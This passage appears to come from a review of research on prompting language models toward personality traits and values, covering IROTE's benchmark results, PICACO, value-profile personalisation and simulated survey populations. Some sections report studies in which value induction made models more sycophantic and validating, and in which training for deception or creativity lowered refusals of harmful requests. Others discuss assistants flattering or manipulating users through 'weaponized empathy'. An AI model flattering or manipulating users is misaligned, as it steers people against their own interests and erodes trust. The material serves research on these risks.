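The largest departure concerns models such as GPT-4o, which don't reveal how likely they consider a given text. Both working scores need such probabilities. Bai and colleagues replaced them with the model's own ratings from 0 to 10, averaged over three questions about a pair of texts:

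- How high is the conditional probability of Text 1 given Text 2?
- How strongly does Text 1 support or imply Text 2?
- How likely is it that Text 1 was generated from Text 2, where 0 means unrelated and 10 means almost identical?

These questions measure different things. "I keep a first-aid kit at home" strongly implies "I care about safety", but someone who cares about safety could write thousands of other sentences, so the probability of that exact sentence is tiny. The second question also reverses the direction of the other two, starting from Text 1 instead of Text 2. The program runs every question twice, with the labels swapped the second time. If it averages the two results, the rating combines the probability of a candidate given the reflection with the probability of the reflection given the candidate.

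A scale from 0 to 10 is also far too coarse for probabilities of whole sentences. If the model gives each word of a 15-word sentence a probability of 0.3, the sentence has a probability of about 14 in a billion. With a probability of 0.2 per word, it would be more than 400 times less likely. This lowers the natural logarithm of the probability by about 6, which is enough to determine which reflection is selected. But 0 on the rating scale means a probability of essentially zero, so both sentences should be rated 0. A model that gives them useful ratings must be rating something else, most likely how similar the texts are in meaning.

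The derivations don't hold for such ratings. Probabilities must add up to 1 over all possible texts, and the probability of several texts together must equal the product of each one's probability given those before it. The sorted formula for compactness depends on the second rule, and the lower bound for evocativeness also needs proper probabilities. A model's ratings don't have to obey either rule. For GPT-4o, then, IROTE searches for a short text that the model rates as similar to all the candidates and that produces high questionnaire scores, rather than maximising total correlation, mutual information, or even a bound on them.

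The claim is somewhat stronger for open models such as Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, because a program can read their probabilities directly. But even for these models, mutual information still doesn't match the goal, there is still no penalty for length, and $\beta$ is still unused.

The method may still work well. Keeping what several good prompts have in common and testing the result is a reasonable way to search, whatever the formulas behind it. But good results from the method wouldn't confirm the information theory. A more direct test would compare IROTE with a simpler search that drops the compactness score and tells the model to shorten the best list to 50 words.

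## How well optimised self-reflections work

IROTE searches for reflections that raise questionnaire scores, so its value depends on how those reflections affect other tasks. Bai and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o and two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, using 20 traits: Schwartz's ten values, the five moral foundations and the Big Five. For each trait, they placed the same reflection before every task.

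### The eight tests

For the final test, Bai and colleagues replaced the questionnaires used in the searches with the SVS, the MFQ-2 and the BFI-2, scored out of 10. These are closely related to the first set, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a reflection works in other settings.

The other five tests use different tasks:

- **AdAEM:** The model gives its opinion on 1,520 controversial questions. The score is the percentage of replies whose reasons express the target value.
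- **Offensive and Racist:** In these two tests, the model rates tweets from research on toxic language on a five-point scale. A higher score apparently means harsher ratings.
- **MoralPrompt:** The model completes 2,397 passages written to lead it into violating a moral foundation. A classifier checks the completions, and the score is the percentage with a violation, so lower is better.
- **ROC:** The model writes short stories that must contain certain words. GPT-4o rates from 1 to 5 how strongly 100 stories show the trait.

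Bai and colleagues adapted four rival methods to the same traits: PICLe, ICDPO, Anthology and EvoPrompt. PICLe and ICDPO need token probabilities, so they could not be used with GPT-4o. Each cell in the table gives the score without a persona, then the score with IROTE, with the best rival in brackets.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVS | 7.41 → 8.16 (EvoPrompt 8.22) | 6.78 → 8.36 (Anthology 8.50) | 7.01 → 8.45 (Anthology 8.59) |
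| MFQ-2 | 7.99 → 8.97 (EvoPrompt 8.40) | 8.00 → 9.23 (ICDPO 9.43) | 7.53 → 9.31 (EvoPrompt 9.56) |
| BFI-2 | 6.78 → 8.32 (EvoPrompt 8.47) | 6.22 → 8.01 (PICLe 8.11) | 6.94 → 8.54 (EvoPrompt 8.48) |
| AdAEM | 32.7 → 80.0 (PICLe 79.1) | 32.5 → 56.6 (PICLe 54.3) | 33.6 → 92.7 (Anthology 93.1) |
| Offensive | 3.54 → 3.99 (PICLe 4.01) | 3.56 → 4.21 (ICDPO 4.08) | 2.95 → 3.38 (EvoPrompt 3.46) |
| Racist | 3.09 → 3.73 (EvoPrompt 3.67) | 3.27 → 3.86 (PICLe 3.78) | 2.30 → 2.76 (EvoPrompt 2.74) |
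| MoralPrompt (lower is better) | 65.4 → 36.1 (EvoPrompt 40.6) | 72.2 → 33.8 (EvoPrompt 34.5) | 65.9 → 47.1 (EvoPrompt 45.7) |
| ROC | 3.11 → 4.36 (EvoPrompt 4.23) | 3.68 → 4.45 (PICLe 4.28) | 3.56 → 4.63 (EvoPrompt 4.59) |

These are the AAAI scores with two errors corrected. The preprint's trait-by-trait results show that the published table swaps the small models' no-persona scores on MoralPrompt and also swaps PICLe's scores on the two tweet tests.

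IROTE scored best in only 2 of the 9 questionnaire comparisons, but in 11 of the other 15. This supports the claim that its reflections carry over beyond questionnaires better than the rivals' prompts do. However, many of the leads are small, and the results come without margins of error.

### Questionnaires

The SVS leaves little room for improvement. No trait score on it exceeds 8.75, which seems to be the ceiling, and Qwen scored 8.75 on eight of the ten values with Anthology's backstories. Qwen's published averages also don't match its trait scores, which average 7.96 for IROTE and 8.69 for Anthology. That puts IROTE fourth on this test, although Bai and colleagues report that it always ranks first or second. Nearly half of the gap to Anthology comes from the power value, where IROTE raised Qwen's score only from 4.58 to 5.21. Qwen's reflection for power may have been as mild as GPT-4o's.

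With an agreeable reflection, GPT-4o scored 6.00 for agreeableness on the BFI-2, slightly less than without one (6.31). EvoPrompt and Anthology also scored exactly 6.00. A scoring mistake probably explains this. The BFI-2 has 12 items per trait, and if the best answer to an item earns 10 points and the worst earns 2, a perfectly agreeable model gets 6.00 when half the items are scored backwards. The same arithmetic gives 9.33 with one item scored backwards and 8.00 with three. GPT-4o scored exactly 9.33 for conscientiousness with all three methods and without a persona, and 8.00 for extraversion with both IROTE and Anthology. If the scoring is wrong in this way, the BFI-2 can hardly distinguish between good prompts for these traits.

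On the MFQ-2, ICDPO did best with Mistral, at 9.43. But on MoralPrompt, 74.1% of Mistral's completions with ICDPO violated the target foundation, slightly more than without any persona. This is a clear case of superficial elicitation. Bai and colleagues found another in a preliminary experiment, where they expanded the questionnaire items into many similar questions for PICLe. The model then did well on the test questionnaires but very badly on the other tasks.

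### Opinions and values

GPT-4o expressed the target value in about a third of its AdAEM replies without a persona, 92.7% with IROTE and 93.1% with Anthology. In the preprint, IROTE's figure was 91.45%, and it trailed Anthology because of hedonism, which GPT-4o expressed in 3.8% of replies without a persona, 21.3% with EvoPrompt, 59.0% with IROTE and 81.4% with Anthology. On the other nine values, IROTE averaged 95.1% and Anthology 94.4%. All ten of IROTE's percentages in the preprint are multiples of 0.5, unlike those of the other methods, so they may come from only 200 questions.

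GPT-4o expressed tradition in 100% of its replies when its reflection was about tradition, and the result was the same for universalism. Expressing one value in every reply is more like a caricature than a person. The test also rewards repeating the reflection. The security reflection includes the words "I prioritize safety, security, and stability", and a reply that lists security among its reasons counts as a success even if the opinion hasn't changed.

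Dilemmas are a harder test because the model has to give up one value for another. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han and colleagues used dilemmas to test activation steering. Similar dilemmas could show whether IROTE changes a model's priorities or only adds another argument to its replies.

Surprisingly, Mistral expressed security less often with the security reflection (57.4% of replies) than without a persona (72.9%), and every competing method lowered the figure even more. The test requires a fixed answer format, and extra text in the prompt may have made Mistral break this format more often. Examples unrelated to the target value also lowered Mistral's scores on nine of the ten values, which fits this explanation.

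### Tweets

The tweet tests are the weakest evidence because they score every value in the same direction. Harsher ratings count as a success for power and hedonism as well as for benevolence. A model that rated every tweet as extremely racist would apparently get the top score for all ten values.

With IROTE, GPT-4o's average offensiveness ratings were between 3.35 and 3.61 for all ten values, compared with 2.95 without a persona. The power reflection led to a rating of 3.49 and the universalism reflection to 3.45, although these values are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. The reflections therefore made GPT-4o rate tweets as more offensive in general, with little sign that the particular value mattered. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this benchmark covers only values related to safety, but their scores average all ten values.

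### Moral completions

MoralPrompt gives better evidence of transfer. Without any persona, Qwen and GPT-4o both scored a perfect 10 for care on the MFQ-2, but about 63% of their MoralPrompt completions violated care. With a care reflection, the share fell to 21% for Qwen and 51% for GPT-4o. Their questionnaire scores were already at the maximum, so the reflections did more than improve self-reports.

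It is less clear that the search helped. If the original MFQ was equally easy for these models, nearly every candidate reflection on care would have had the top score, and the search would have had little basis for choosing among them. GPT-4o's initial reflections might then have worked almost as well.

EvoPrompt did slightly better than IROTE on GPT-4o, with a violation rate of 45.7% compared with 47.1%. It did better on authority, care and loyalty, and worse on fairness and sanctity. Even with the best method, almost half of the completions contained a violation, though the passages were written to provoke one.

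Bai and colleagues illustrate the test with a passage about an art gallery. Visitors gasp and exchange nervous glances, and Qwen has to continue from the point where they stare at something. Each method supplied a prompt for sanctity:

- **IROTE** used 42 words about purity, ceremonies and untouched nature. Qwen described a glass mosaic of sea and sky that inspires reverence for creation.
- **PICLe** used 79 words of questionnaire-like statements. Qwen described a man who distracts visitors from the exhibits.
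- **EvoPrompt** used 125 words about habits such as eating organic food. Qwen described a damaged artwork and someone who wants to protect it.
- **Anthology** used a 288-word life story about a preacher's child. Qwen described a blasphemous painting that makes the narrator question their beliefs.

IROTE's completion is the purest, but it ignores the nervous glances in the passage. In the PICLe completion, the narrator says the man's behaviour was "neither respectful nor in line with the reverence expected" in the gallery. Someone who values sanctity might well write this. A story has to describe a violation before a character can condemn it, so a completion can get a low violation score by avoiding the subject.

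### Stories

IROTE had the highest story ratings on all three models, and its advantage was clearest for neuroticism. On the BFI-2 questionnaire, GPT-4o scored 9.44 out of 10 for neuroticism with an anxious backstory from Anthology and 9.36 with IROTE. Its stories were much less anxious, with ratings of 1.40 out of 5 without a persona, 2.57 with Anthology, 3.40 with EvoPrompt and 3.61 with IROTE. The self-reflection narrowed the gap between the questionnaire answers and the stories but didn't close it.

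Agreeableness scores could not improve because GPT-4o's stories already received 5.00 without a persona. GPT-4o rated its own stories, and human readers might have rated them differently.

### The averages

The preprint's overall averages are unreliable. It reports an average of 67.67 out of 100 for unprompted Qwen, but the eight printed scores average about 59.6 after conversion to a common scale. The AAAI version reports 60.49, which is the correct mean once the swapped MoralPrompt score is corrected. Most of the other revised averages also match their scores, but PICLe's average on Qwen is listed as 72.44 and should be about 75.5.

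In the AAAI version, IROTE's average score is higher than EvoPrompt's on Qwen (80.0 to 77.7), Mistral (78.7 to 73.7) and GPT-4o (78.2 to 77.2). The individual task scores are a better guide than these averages, because half of each average comes from tests of values and a quarter from the doubtful tweet ratings.

### The missing comparisons

The results table doesn't compare IROTE with a plain description of the trait, such as "You are an extraverted person", so it doesn't show how much a developer gains over writing one sentence. Simple prompts often do well, sometimes better than Profile-LLM's optimised profiles. Wei and colleagues compared their own method with both a plain instruction and P² portraits.

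Some of the included comparisons are also weak. One gives the model the examples most similar to each question, but these examples come from GPT-4o mini's ordinary answers, so they don't show the target trait. This method often did worse than using no persona. Another, Anthology, was designed for base models, but all three models tested here have chat training.

EvoPrompt is the fairest comparison for IROTE. It started from the same ten reflections and used the same format, evaluator and number of rounds. But unlike IROTE, it doesn't summarise the candidates for compactness or show the model their scores. OPRO, which shows scores but has no compactness term, beat EvoPrompt on maths problems. IROTE's lead might therefore come entirely from the scores, and Bai and colleagues report no experiment that drops either term.

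### Reflection length and model size

The length experiment comes closest to testing whether compactness helps. Bai and colleagues ran the search on Qwen2.5-7B with six different word limits. The table shows the percentage improvement over no persona, which for MoralPrompt is the percentage reduction in violations.

| Word limit | AdAEM | MoralPrompt | BFI-2 | ROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 130 | 41 | 24 | 28 |
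| 25 | 125 | 41 | 27 | 31 |
| 50 | 144 | 45 | 23 | 35 |
| 75 | 140 | 54 | 26 | 34 |
| 100 | 133 | 54 | 27 | 33 |
| 150 | 120 | 50 | 25 | 33 |

A fifty-word limit was best on four of the eight tests. But the differences between limits are mostly small, and a ten-word limit gave about 90% of the best improvement on AdAEM and 80% on the stories. A ten-word reflection has room to state little more than the trait and perhaps one action, so a plain instruction might have worked nearly as well.

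Bai and colleagues also point out that Anthology used much longer texts than IROTE and did worse on the tweets. But Anthology's backstories differ from IROTE's reflections in content as well as length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

The effect of model size was tested on versions of Qwen2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The smallest improved least on seven of the eight tests, possibly because it was worse at both writing reflections and using them. Among the larger three, there was no steady trend. The 7B model improved most on opinions, tweets and stories, while the 32B model had the largest reduction in MoralPrompt violations, at 70%, compared with 29% for GPT-4o.

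*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) also found that the effect of size depends on the task. In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, personas strongly affected instruction-following at every size, but affected reasoning less as model size increased.

### More rounds and unrelated questions

In a separate test on moral foundations, Bai and colleagues ran the search on Qwen2.5-7B for ten rounds instead of five. IROTE improved steadily, then levelled off, while EvoPrompt and ICDPO fluctuated. ICDPO isn't normally iterative, so for this comparison they used its outputs as the examples for the next round, which meant early mistakes could accumulate.

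They also tested whether a reflection still works after the conversation changes subject. They put the reflection in the first user message, a weaker position than the system prompt. Qwen then answered ten random questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They repeated this five times, cut the conversations at different lengths and gave Qwen the BFI-2 at each cut.

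Scores fluctuated with all three methods tested, but IROTE held up better than EvoPrompt and PICLe. Exam questions are a sensible choice because personas fade faster during tasks, but ten questions are few compared with the 100 rounds in which Lestat and HAL faded. The test also relies on self-reports and on the questionnaire with the apparent scoring mistake.

### Newer methods and reasoning models

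IROTE is designed only to make a trait as strong as possible. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) tests a wider range of control with 32 values from four theories, including Schwartz's and Moral Foundations Theory. Its prompts tell a model that it strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects something, and the evaluation compares each reply with the model's default. A developer who wants an assistant to care a little less about achievement needs this kind of control, and IROTE's experiments don't show whether a reflection can provide it.

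As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of IROTE or a test of it on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Bai and colleagues list this as an open question. The three models they tested are all from 2024, and the only evidence about newer models comes from other kinds of persona prompts.

*Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) suggests that current models can report a prompted personality accurately but have trouble acting less capable. Across seven runs, the trait levels in the personas explained 79% to 96% of the variation in Big Five scores. The simulated people also took two four-question tests of careful thinking. In all four runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, everyone got full marks, even those whose personas called for little careful thought. In the other three runs, scores followed the personas to some extent, but on one of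 the tests 49% to 82% of the simulated people had perfect scores, compared with 8% of real people.

In *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (2026), assigning reasoning models a role with limited abilities didn't stop them from using abilities the character shouldn't have. Additional instructions about those limits made some models hold back more, but Gemma then sounded less like its character. The wording of the prompt barely affected how well OLMo-3-7B-Think's replies fitted the role. Self-reflections for traits like low conscientiousness could have the same problem, because a model might describe itself as careless without making the mistakes a careless person makes.

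## Personalised assistants

An assistant can suit its user by having a personality the user enjoys or by giving advice that fits what the user values. The two don't have to go together. A cautious retired teacher might like a chatbot that jokes and teases but still want low-risk investment advice.

Anthropic's settings for its assistant Claude mainly control the style of its responses. Anthropic's *Tailor Claude’s responses to your personal style* introduced preset styles such as "Formal" and "Concise", along with custom styles based on samples of the user's own writing. By May 2026, the company was turning custom styles into skills, which are add-ons that users switch on during a conversation. According to *Styles are moving to skills*, users now type a command such as "/concise-pirate-style" to use a custom style. *Understanding Claude's personalization features* explains that styles set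 how Claude formats and delivers its responses, while profile preferences and project instructions give it context and guidance. Users could describe their values in those preferences, but a list of values doesn't indicate which ones matter for a particular question.

### Why a user needs a value profile

An assistant can suit a user's personality without copying it. An anxious traveller may well prefer a three-hour layover to a 45-minute one, but doesn't want an anxious travel agent. *PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain how an assistant could infer preferences from a user's Big Five traits.

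They tested the idea on an existing benchmark, in which a model picks which of four answers suits a user. Accuracy was 46% with no information about the user and 67.5% with five of the user's preferences on other subjects. It rose to 82.5% when all five preferences reflected the trait behind the question, but adding two mismatched ones cut it to 73%. However, the researchers had labelled the traits in advance, and a real chat history has no such labels. On a second set of questions, which they wrote themselves, a search tool trained to find preferences that share a trait reached 43% without labels, compared with 30% for an ordinary search by meaning and 25% for guessing.

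An assistant may need to know only one trait to choose a user's layover, but harder decisions involve conflicting values. Suppose two people are each offered a better job abroad while a parent is ill. Both value achievement highly, but only one also ranks benevolence near the top. Advice based on achievement alone would be the same for both and wrong for at least one. It also helps to know which values a person ranks low, because these show what they would give up.

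### One instruction for several values

Listing several values in a prompt often isn't enough, because the model may act on some and ignore the rest. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PICACO*, call this the instruction bottleneck. Their method, first released in July 2025, searches for a single instruction that brings out all the values at once. It scores each response $y$ to a task $x$ roughly like this:

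$$\beta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log q_\omega(v_k \mid x, y) - \log q_\phi(s \mid x, y)$$

$q_\omega$ is an evaluator's estimate of how well the response reflects the value $v_k$, and $K$ is the number of values. The second term lowers the score if the response copies from $s$, the text that illustrates the values, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the terms. The formula comes from total correlation. PICACO applies this measure to the values and the response, while IROTE applies it to candidate reflections.

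The logarithms favour consistent scores, as they do in IROTE's score for evocativeness. A response that scores 0.7 on all four values therefore ranks above one that scores 0.9 on three and 0.1 on the fourth, though both average 0.7.

The search alternates between two steps for ten rounds:

1. The target model responds to 50 tasks with the current instruction. For each task, the program keeps the ten best responses found so far.
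2. The program tries new instructions and picks the one that makes the good responses most likely, with a correction for the copying that the model does without any instruction.

The study tested two sets of Schwartz's values. The "Confucian" set contains benevolence, conformity, tradition and security, and the "liberal" set contains universalism, self-direction, hedonism and stimulation. For each set, GPT-4o rated responses to 800 test questions on a scale of 1 to 5.

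| Prompt | GPT-3.5, Confucian | GPT-3.5, liberal | Llama 3.1 8B, Confucian | Llama 3.1 8B, liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.41 | 2.66 | 3.29 | 2.67 |
| Plain instruction | 3.31 | 2.73 | 3.16 | 2.65 |
| Handwritten prompt with sample answers | 3.62 | 3.03 | 3.53 | 3.03 |
| OPRO | 3.71 | 2.96 | 3.44 | 2.93 |
| PICACO | 3.79 | 3.14 | 3.47 | 2.99 |

PICACO did best on GPT-3.5, but the handwritten prompt was slightly better on Llama. OPRO was slightly ahead on both models when the target was eight values related to helpfulness and harmlessness. PICACO's main advantage is its consistently good results. On 72 tasks of other kinds, including creative writing, the handwritten prompt lowered GPT-3.5's Confucian score from 3.49 to 2.65, while PICACO raised it to 3.60.

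The plain instruction lowered Confucian scores on both models. Some responses named the target values and added generic remarks that had little to do with the question. The researchers therefore lowered the scores of irrelevant responses, which would otherwise have counted as successful elicitation. This penalty probably explains why a plain instruction could do worse than no instruction.

The formula gives every value the same weight, so it can't represent a person who cares a lot about tradition but only a little about security. PICACO is also meant mainly for values that don't conflict. Jiang and colleagues tried it on opposed pairs such as tradition and hedonism, but reported only individual examples.

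### Choosing the values that matter for a question

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) starts from a real person's priorities. It uses PVQ answers from 959 Americans, scored on a later version of Schwartz's theory that divides the ten values into 19 narrower ones. Scores are relative to each person's own average, so they can be negative.

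For each question, a language model rates how relevant every value is, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The program multiplies this rating $r_v$ by the user's score $u_v$ and selects the two values with the highest products:

$$s_v = u_v \cdot r_v$$

Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job for a start-up. With invented numbers and the simpler ten-value names, the calculation might look like this:

| Value | User's score | Relevance | Product |
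|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Security | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Achievement | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Stimulation | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 |

Benevolence is this user's highest value, but it has no bearing on the question. The prompt therefore includes instructions to prioritise security and achievement, with a short definition of each, and to give little weight to stimulation, which is relevant to the question but unimportant to the user. Leaving out this last instruction made the responses fit users' profiles less well.

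The target model, Llama 3.1 8B, was tested with 152 very different profiles and a set of dilemmas that each pitted two values against each other. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each response expressed the relevant values, and the researchers correlated those ratings with the user's priorities. GPT-4o rated how well the reasoning supported the advice on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Method | Fit with the user's values | Reasoning |
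|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity in the prompt | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values in the prompt | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Selected values, plus activation steering | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Selected values, plus fine-tuning | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Demographic details barely helped. On both measures, selecting values worked better than listing them all, and the methods ranked in the same order of fit for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Fine-tuning and steering improved the fit further but reduced reasoning quality much more than prompting did.

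The loss may be smaller than it appears in the table. When 52 people rated a sample of the responses, the average was 4.10 without personalisation, 4.04 with selected values in the prompt and 3.88 when fine-tuning was added. GPT-4o also gave lower marks to advice based on personal values such as power and achievement, even when only the prompt had changed. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that GPT-4o was partly marking down the values themselves.

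The benefit may also be smaller. In a second study, 51 people rated how strongly responses expressed particular values. The average rating for the two selected values rose only from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale, a difference a reader would hardly notice. The researchers didn't ask users whether the advice fitted their own values, because people might confuse that with liking the response. So it is still unclear whether users would find the method's advice more useful.

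All the methods performed worst for users who highly value power or achievement. These values conflict with the model's helpful and cautious default, as do prompts for neuroticism and psychopathy.

### When the user and the model disagree

Poole and Jahanbakhsh scored one response per question, but people often talk a decision through. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) staged ten-turn conversations between an assistant and a second model that played the user. Each conversation involved a trade-off between self-direction and security or between universalism and power. The researchers could push the two models towards the same value or opposite ones. They measured the assistant's leaning with a probe, a simple formula trained to detect values in a model's internal activity.

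Without instructions, all three assistants leaned towards self-direction and universalism. When the user and the assistant had opposite instructions, the side that matched this default won in 39 of 48 cases, and it made little difference whether the user or the assistant was arguing for it. The count somewhat understates the effect of the opposing instructions, because a prompt that halved a strong leaning towards self-direction would still count as a loss for security.

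A personalised assistant would normally share its user's values, so the cases where both favour the same value are more relevant to it. Even in these cases, the model could return to its default values. In one set of conversations, both Llama 3.1 8B and its user had instructions to favour power. Llama moved towards power for three or four turns, but with an ordinary system prompt it favoured universalism again by turn seven, even though the user had pushed for power throughout. Personas also fade over long conversations, but this change took only a few minutes' worth of talk.

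Averaging scores over a conversation can hide a change between replies. When Qwen3-14B was prompted for self-direction and the user favoured security, it scored 2.10 in its first reply and between 0.1 and 0.4 in all the others. The average still favoured self-direction.

The researchers also tried adding a reminder whenever a judge model noticed the assistant drifting. This kept Llama favouring power in the case above, but reminders did no better than the ordinary prompt on self-direction and security. Activation steering prevented drift better but often ruined the text. When the researchers steered Qwen towards security, with a user who wanted the same, its coherence fell from about 84 to 25 out of 100 because it kept repeating itself.

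The probe is only moderately accurate, and Liscio and colleagues didn't check its readings of the conversations against human judgement. Real users may also be more persuasive or less consistent than the simulated one. But the pattern fits the single-response results, in which the values furthest from the default were the hardest to bring out.

### How raising one value moves others

Schwartz's circle implies that making an assistant more concerned with security also changes at least one of its other values. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) measured how much other values change when a prompt or training targets one. Four models judged actions in everyday social situations before and after the prompting or training. The prompts contained two, four or eight examples and aimed either to strengthen security or to weaken power, hedonism or stimulation.

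For each pair of values, the researchers calculated whether the two shifted together across situations. They combined these correlations into one number, the tax:

$$\text{nVAT} = \frac{\lVert R \rVert_F}{\sqrt{|V|}}$$

$R$ is the table of correlations, $\lVert R \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and $|V|$ is the number of values, here ten. A high tax means that the values changed together, whether for better or worse.

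With prompting, the tax stayed between 0.09 and 0.15, although the effect on the target value varied widely. Prompts against hedonism moved Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by up to 0.83 in the intended direction, while prompts against stimulation moved GPT-4o-mini in the wrong direction every time. The size of the intended change therefore predicted the side effects poorly. Conformity, tradition and security were often the values that moved most closely with others.

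These taxes are small. They are possible only if the table omits each value's perfect correlation with itself, which alone would bring the tax to 1. Across the remaining 90 entries, a tax of 0.12 means a typical correlation of about 0.04. Prompting one value evidently shifts others, but the values mostly don't move closely together.

The study also includes experiments in training a small model, Qwen3-4B. DPO gave the best result for weakening power, a gain of 0.125 with a tax of 0.131. Prompting the same model gave slightly smaller gains of 0.07 to 0.09, with a slightly lower tax of 0.10 or 0.11.

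### Whether people recognise themselves

A measured match between a model and a person is of little use if the person doesn't recognise it. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people in their twenties chatted for about a month with Day, a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4 that behaved like a friend, and also took the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). A model then answered five questions on each person's behalf, about subjects such as wealth and what love means to them. Participants rated four versions of every answer from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"), without knowing where each came from.

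| Basis of the answer | Wealth | Community or freedom | Personal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The person's PVQ scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the person | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

People recognised themselves in the answers. Nineteen numbers from a questionnaire, which a developer can collect in a few minutes, worked nearly as well as a month of conversation. The chats mainly added personal details and a familiar way of talking. Some participants agreed with an answer but said they would never put it like that, and the single rating can't separate agreement with the content from recognition of the wording.

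A model was less reliable at working out people's values from their chats. It predicted their answers to the PVQ's 57 items, and 64% of the predictions were within one point of the actual answer. This is a loose margin, because a prediction of 4 is within one point of any answer from 3 to 5. When participants compared unlabelled charts of the predictions and of their own answers, 15 of the 20 preferred the one showing their own answers.

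The model sometimes made odd errors, such as taking one man's mention of a cheap kebab as a sign that he didn't care about wealth. Another participant had rated national security 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because the subject had never come up. After reading the model's explanation, he decided that it was right and that he just didn't think about national security. An assistant that explains a wrong profile fluently can therefore change how people see themselves.

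By the end, 13 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values, and 17 worried about companies building value profiles. The participants were young people from the researchers' own networks, so other users might react differently.

### Side effects of giving a model values

Inducing a value in a model can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection to that value. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) induced 15 values in eight open models, using a prompt, training with DPO, or both. Most of the values were everyday qualities in an assistant, such as empathy, honesty, humour and creativity, but they also included deception and violence.

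They measured the side effects in models that had both the training and the prompt:

- **Related values:** Models trained for creativity also expressed innovation, and those trained for justice also expressed fairness.
- **Safety:** Empathy, honesty and legality made models refuse more harmful requests, and deception and violence made them refuse fewer. Creativity lowered refusals even more than deception or violence did.
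- **Human-like language:** All 15 values led to more expressions of empathy and more validation of the user. Models trained for humour also talked as if they had a body.

The study doesn't show how much of the side effects a prompt alone would cause. But in models that already had chat training, the prompt increased expression of the target value much more than the new training did. These models expressed the value in about 3% of their texts by default, about 4% after the new training and 16% to 54% with just a prompt. The prompt probably contributed to the side effects too.

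Other evidence of harm comes from training. In *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* (2025), Sooyung Choi and colleagues examined the safety of models they had fine-tuned on Schwartz values such as benevolence and achievement. Chen and Shen cite this work as evidence that such fine-tuning can amplify harmful behaviour. Arora and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* study in which Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warmer and found that they became more sycophantic and made more factual mistakes. Prompting a model to be benevolent or warm may not have the same effects as training it to be, but developers shouldn't rule them out.

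### Helping users or winning them over

The main argument for matching an assistant to its user is that many requests for advice have no single right answer. In a sample of real chats, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that a quarter of the requests for personal advice involved a conflict between values. An assistant without a profile still favours one value over another in these conflicts, usually according to its defaults, which suit some users much better than others.

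An assistant that matches a user's values could end up flattering them, although matching someone's values doesn't require agreeing with them. For example, an assistant that knows a user prizes security can warn them that an investment they are excited about puts their savings at risk. In practice, matching values and flattery may be hard to separate, since even values like honesty and justice made models more validating in Arora and colleagues' experiments.

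There are also good reasons for an assistant to voice values the user doesn't share. Liscio and colleagues cite research in which hearing the other side's reasons reduced people's negative views of ideological opponents. An assistant perfectly matched to the user's values would rarely give such reasons unless asked.

Manipulation is harder to guard against because it uses the same information as good advice. A company that knows a user values tradition can present a product as the traditional choice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh expect value-matched responses to be more persuasive and doubt that any change to the method can prevent this. They suggest telling users when a response is tailored to their values, and they think a profile should be kept only if users consent and can withdraw that consent.

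Yun and colleagues use the term "weaponized empathy" for assistants that seem understanding in order to steer people or get information out of them. They want assistants to keep emotional support separate from suggestions. They also want explanations to include the chat messages a conclusion is based on and the reasons against it. The man who gave up his own answer on national security might have kept it if the assistant had told him that its low score was not based on any messages.

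Users risk becoming attached to an assistant even when nobody intends to manipulate them. Arora and colleagues cite experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, in which sycophantic AI made people less inclined to act prosocially and more dependent on it. Day had no hidden purpose, yet its users chatted with it for more than three hours on average, when the study required a total of 40 minutes.

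## Simulating people and populations

An assistant has to suit one user, but a social scientist who replaces survey participants with prompted models needs answers that match what real people would have said, both individually and across the population.

### What a simulation has to get right

A simulation's answers can be close to each person's real answers and still miss how people differ. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two people rate their lack of control as 2 and 4 out of 7. A simulation that answers 3 for both is off by one point each time. One that answers 3 and 5 is also off by one point each time, but it correctly ranks the second person higher. Both simulations are equally accurate, and only a correlation across people shows the difference.

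The spread of answers matters too. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) measures it by dividing the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the real ones:

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{twin}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

A ratio below 1 means the simulated people are too alike. In the example, answering 3 for both people gives a ratio of 0, and answering 3 and 5 gives 1.

Finally, traits, attitudes and behaviour have to correlate in a simulation as they do in people. A simulation could match the human average on every question and still show no correlation between valuing benevolence and giving to charity.

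### A population built from values

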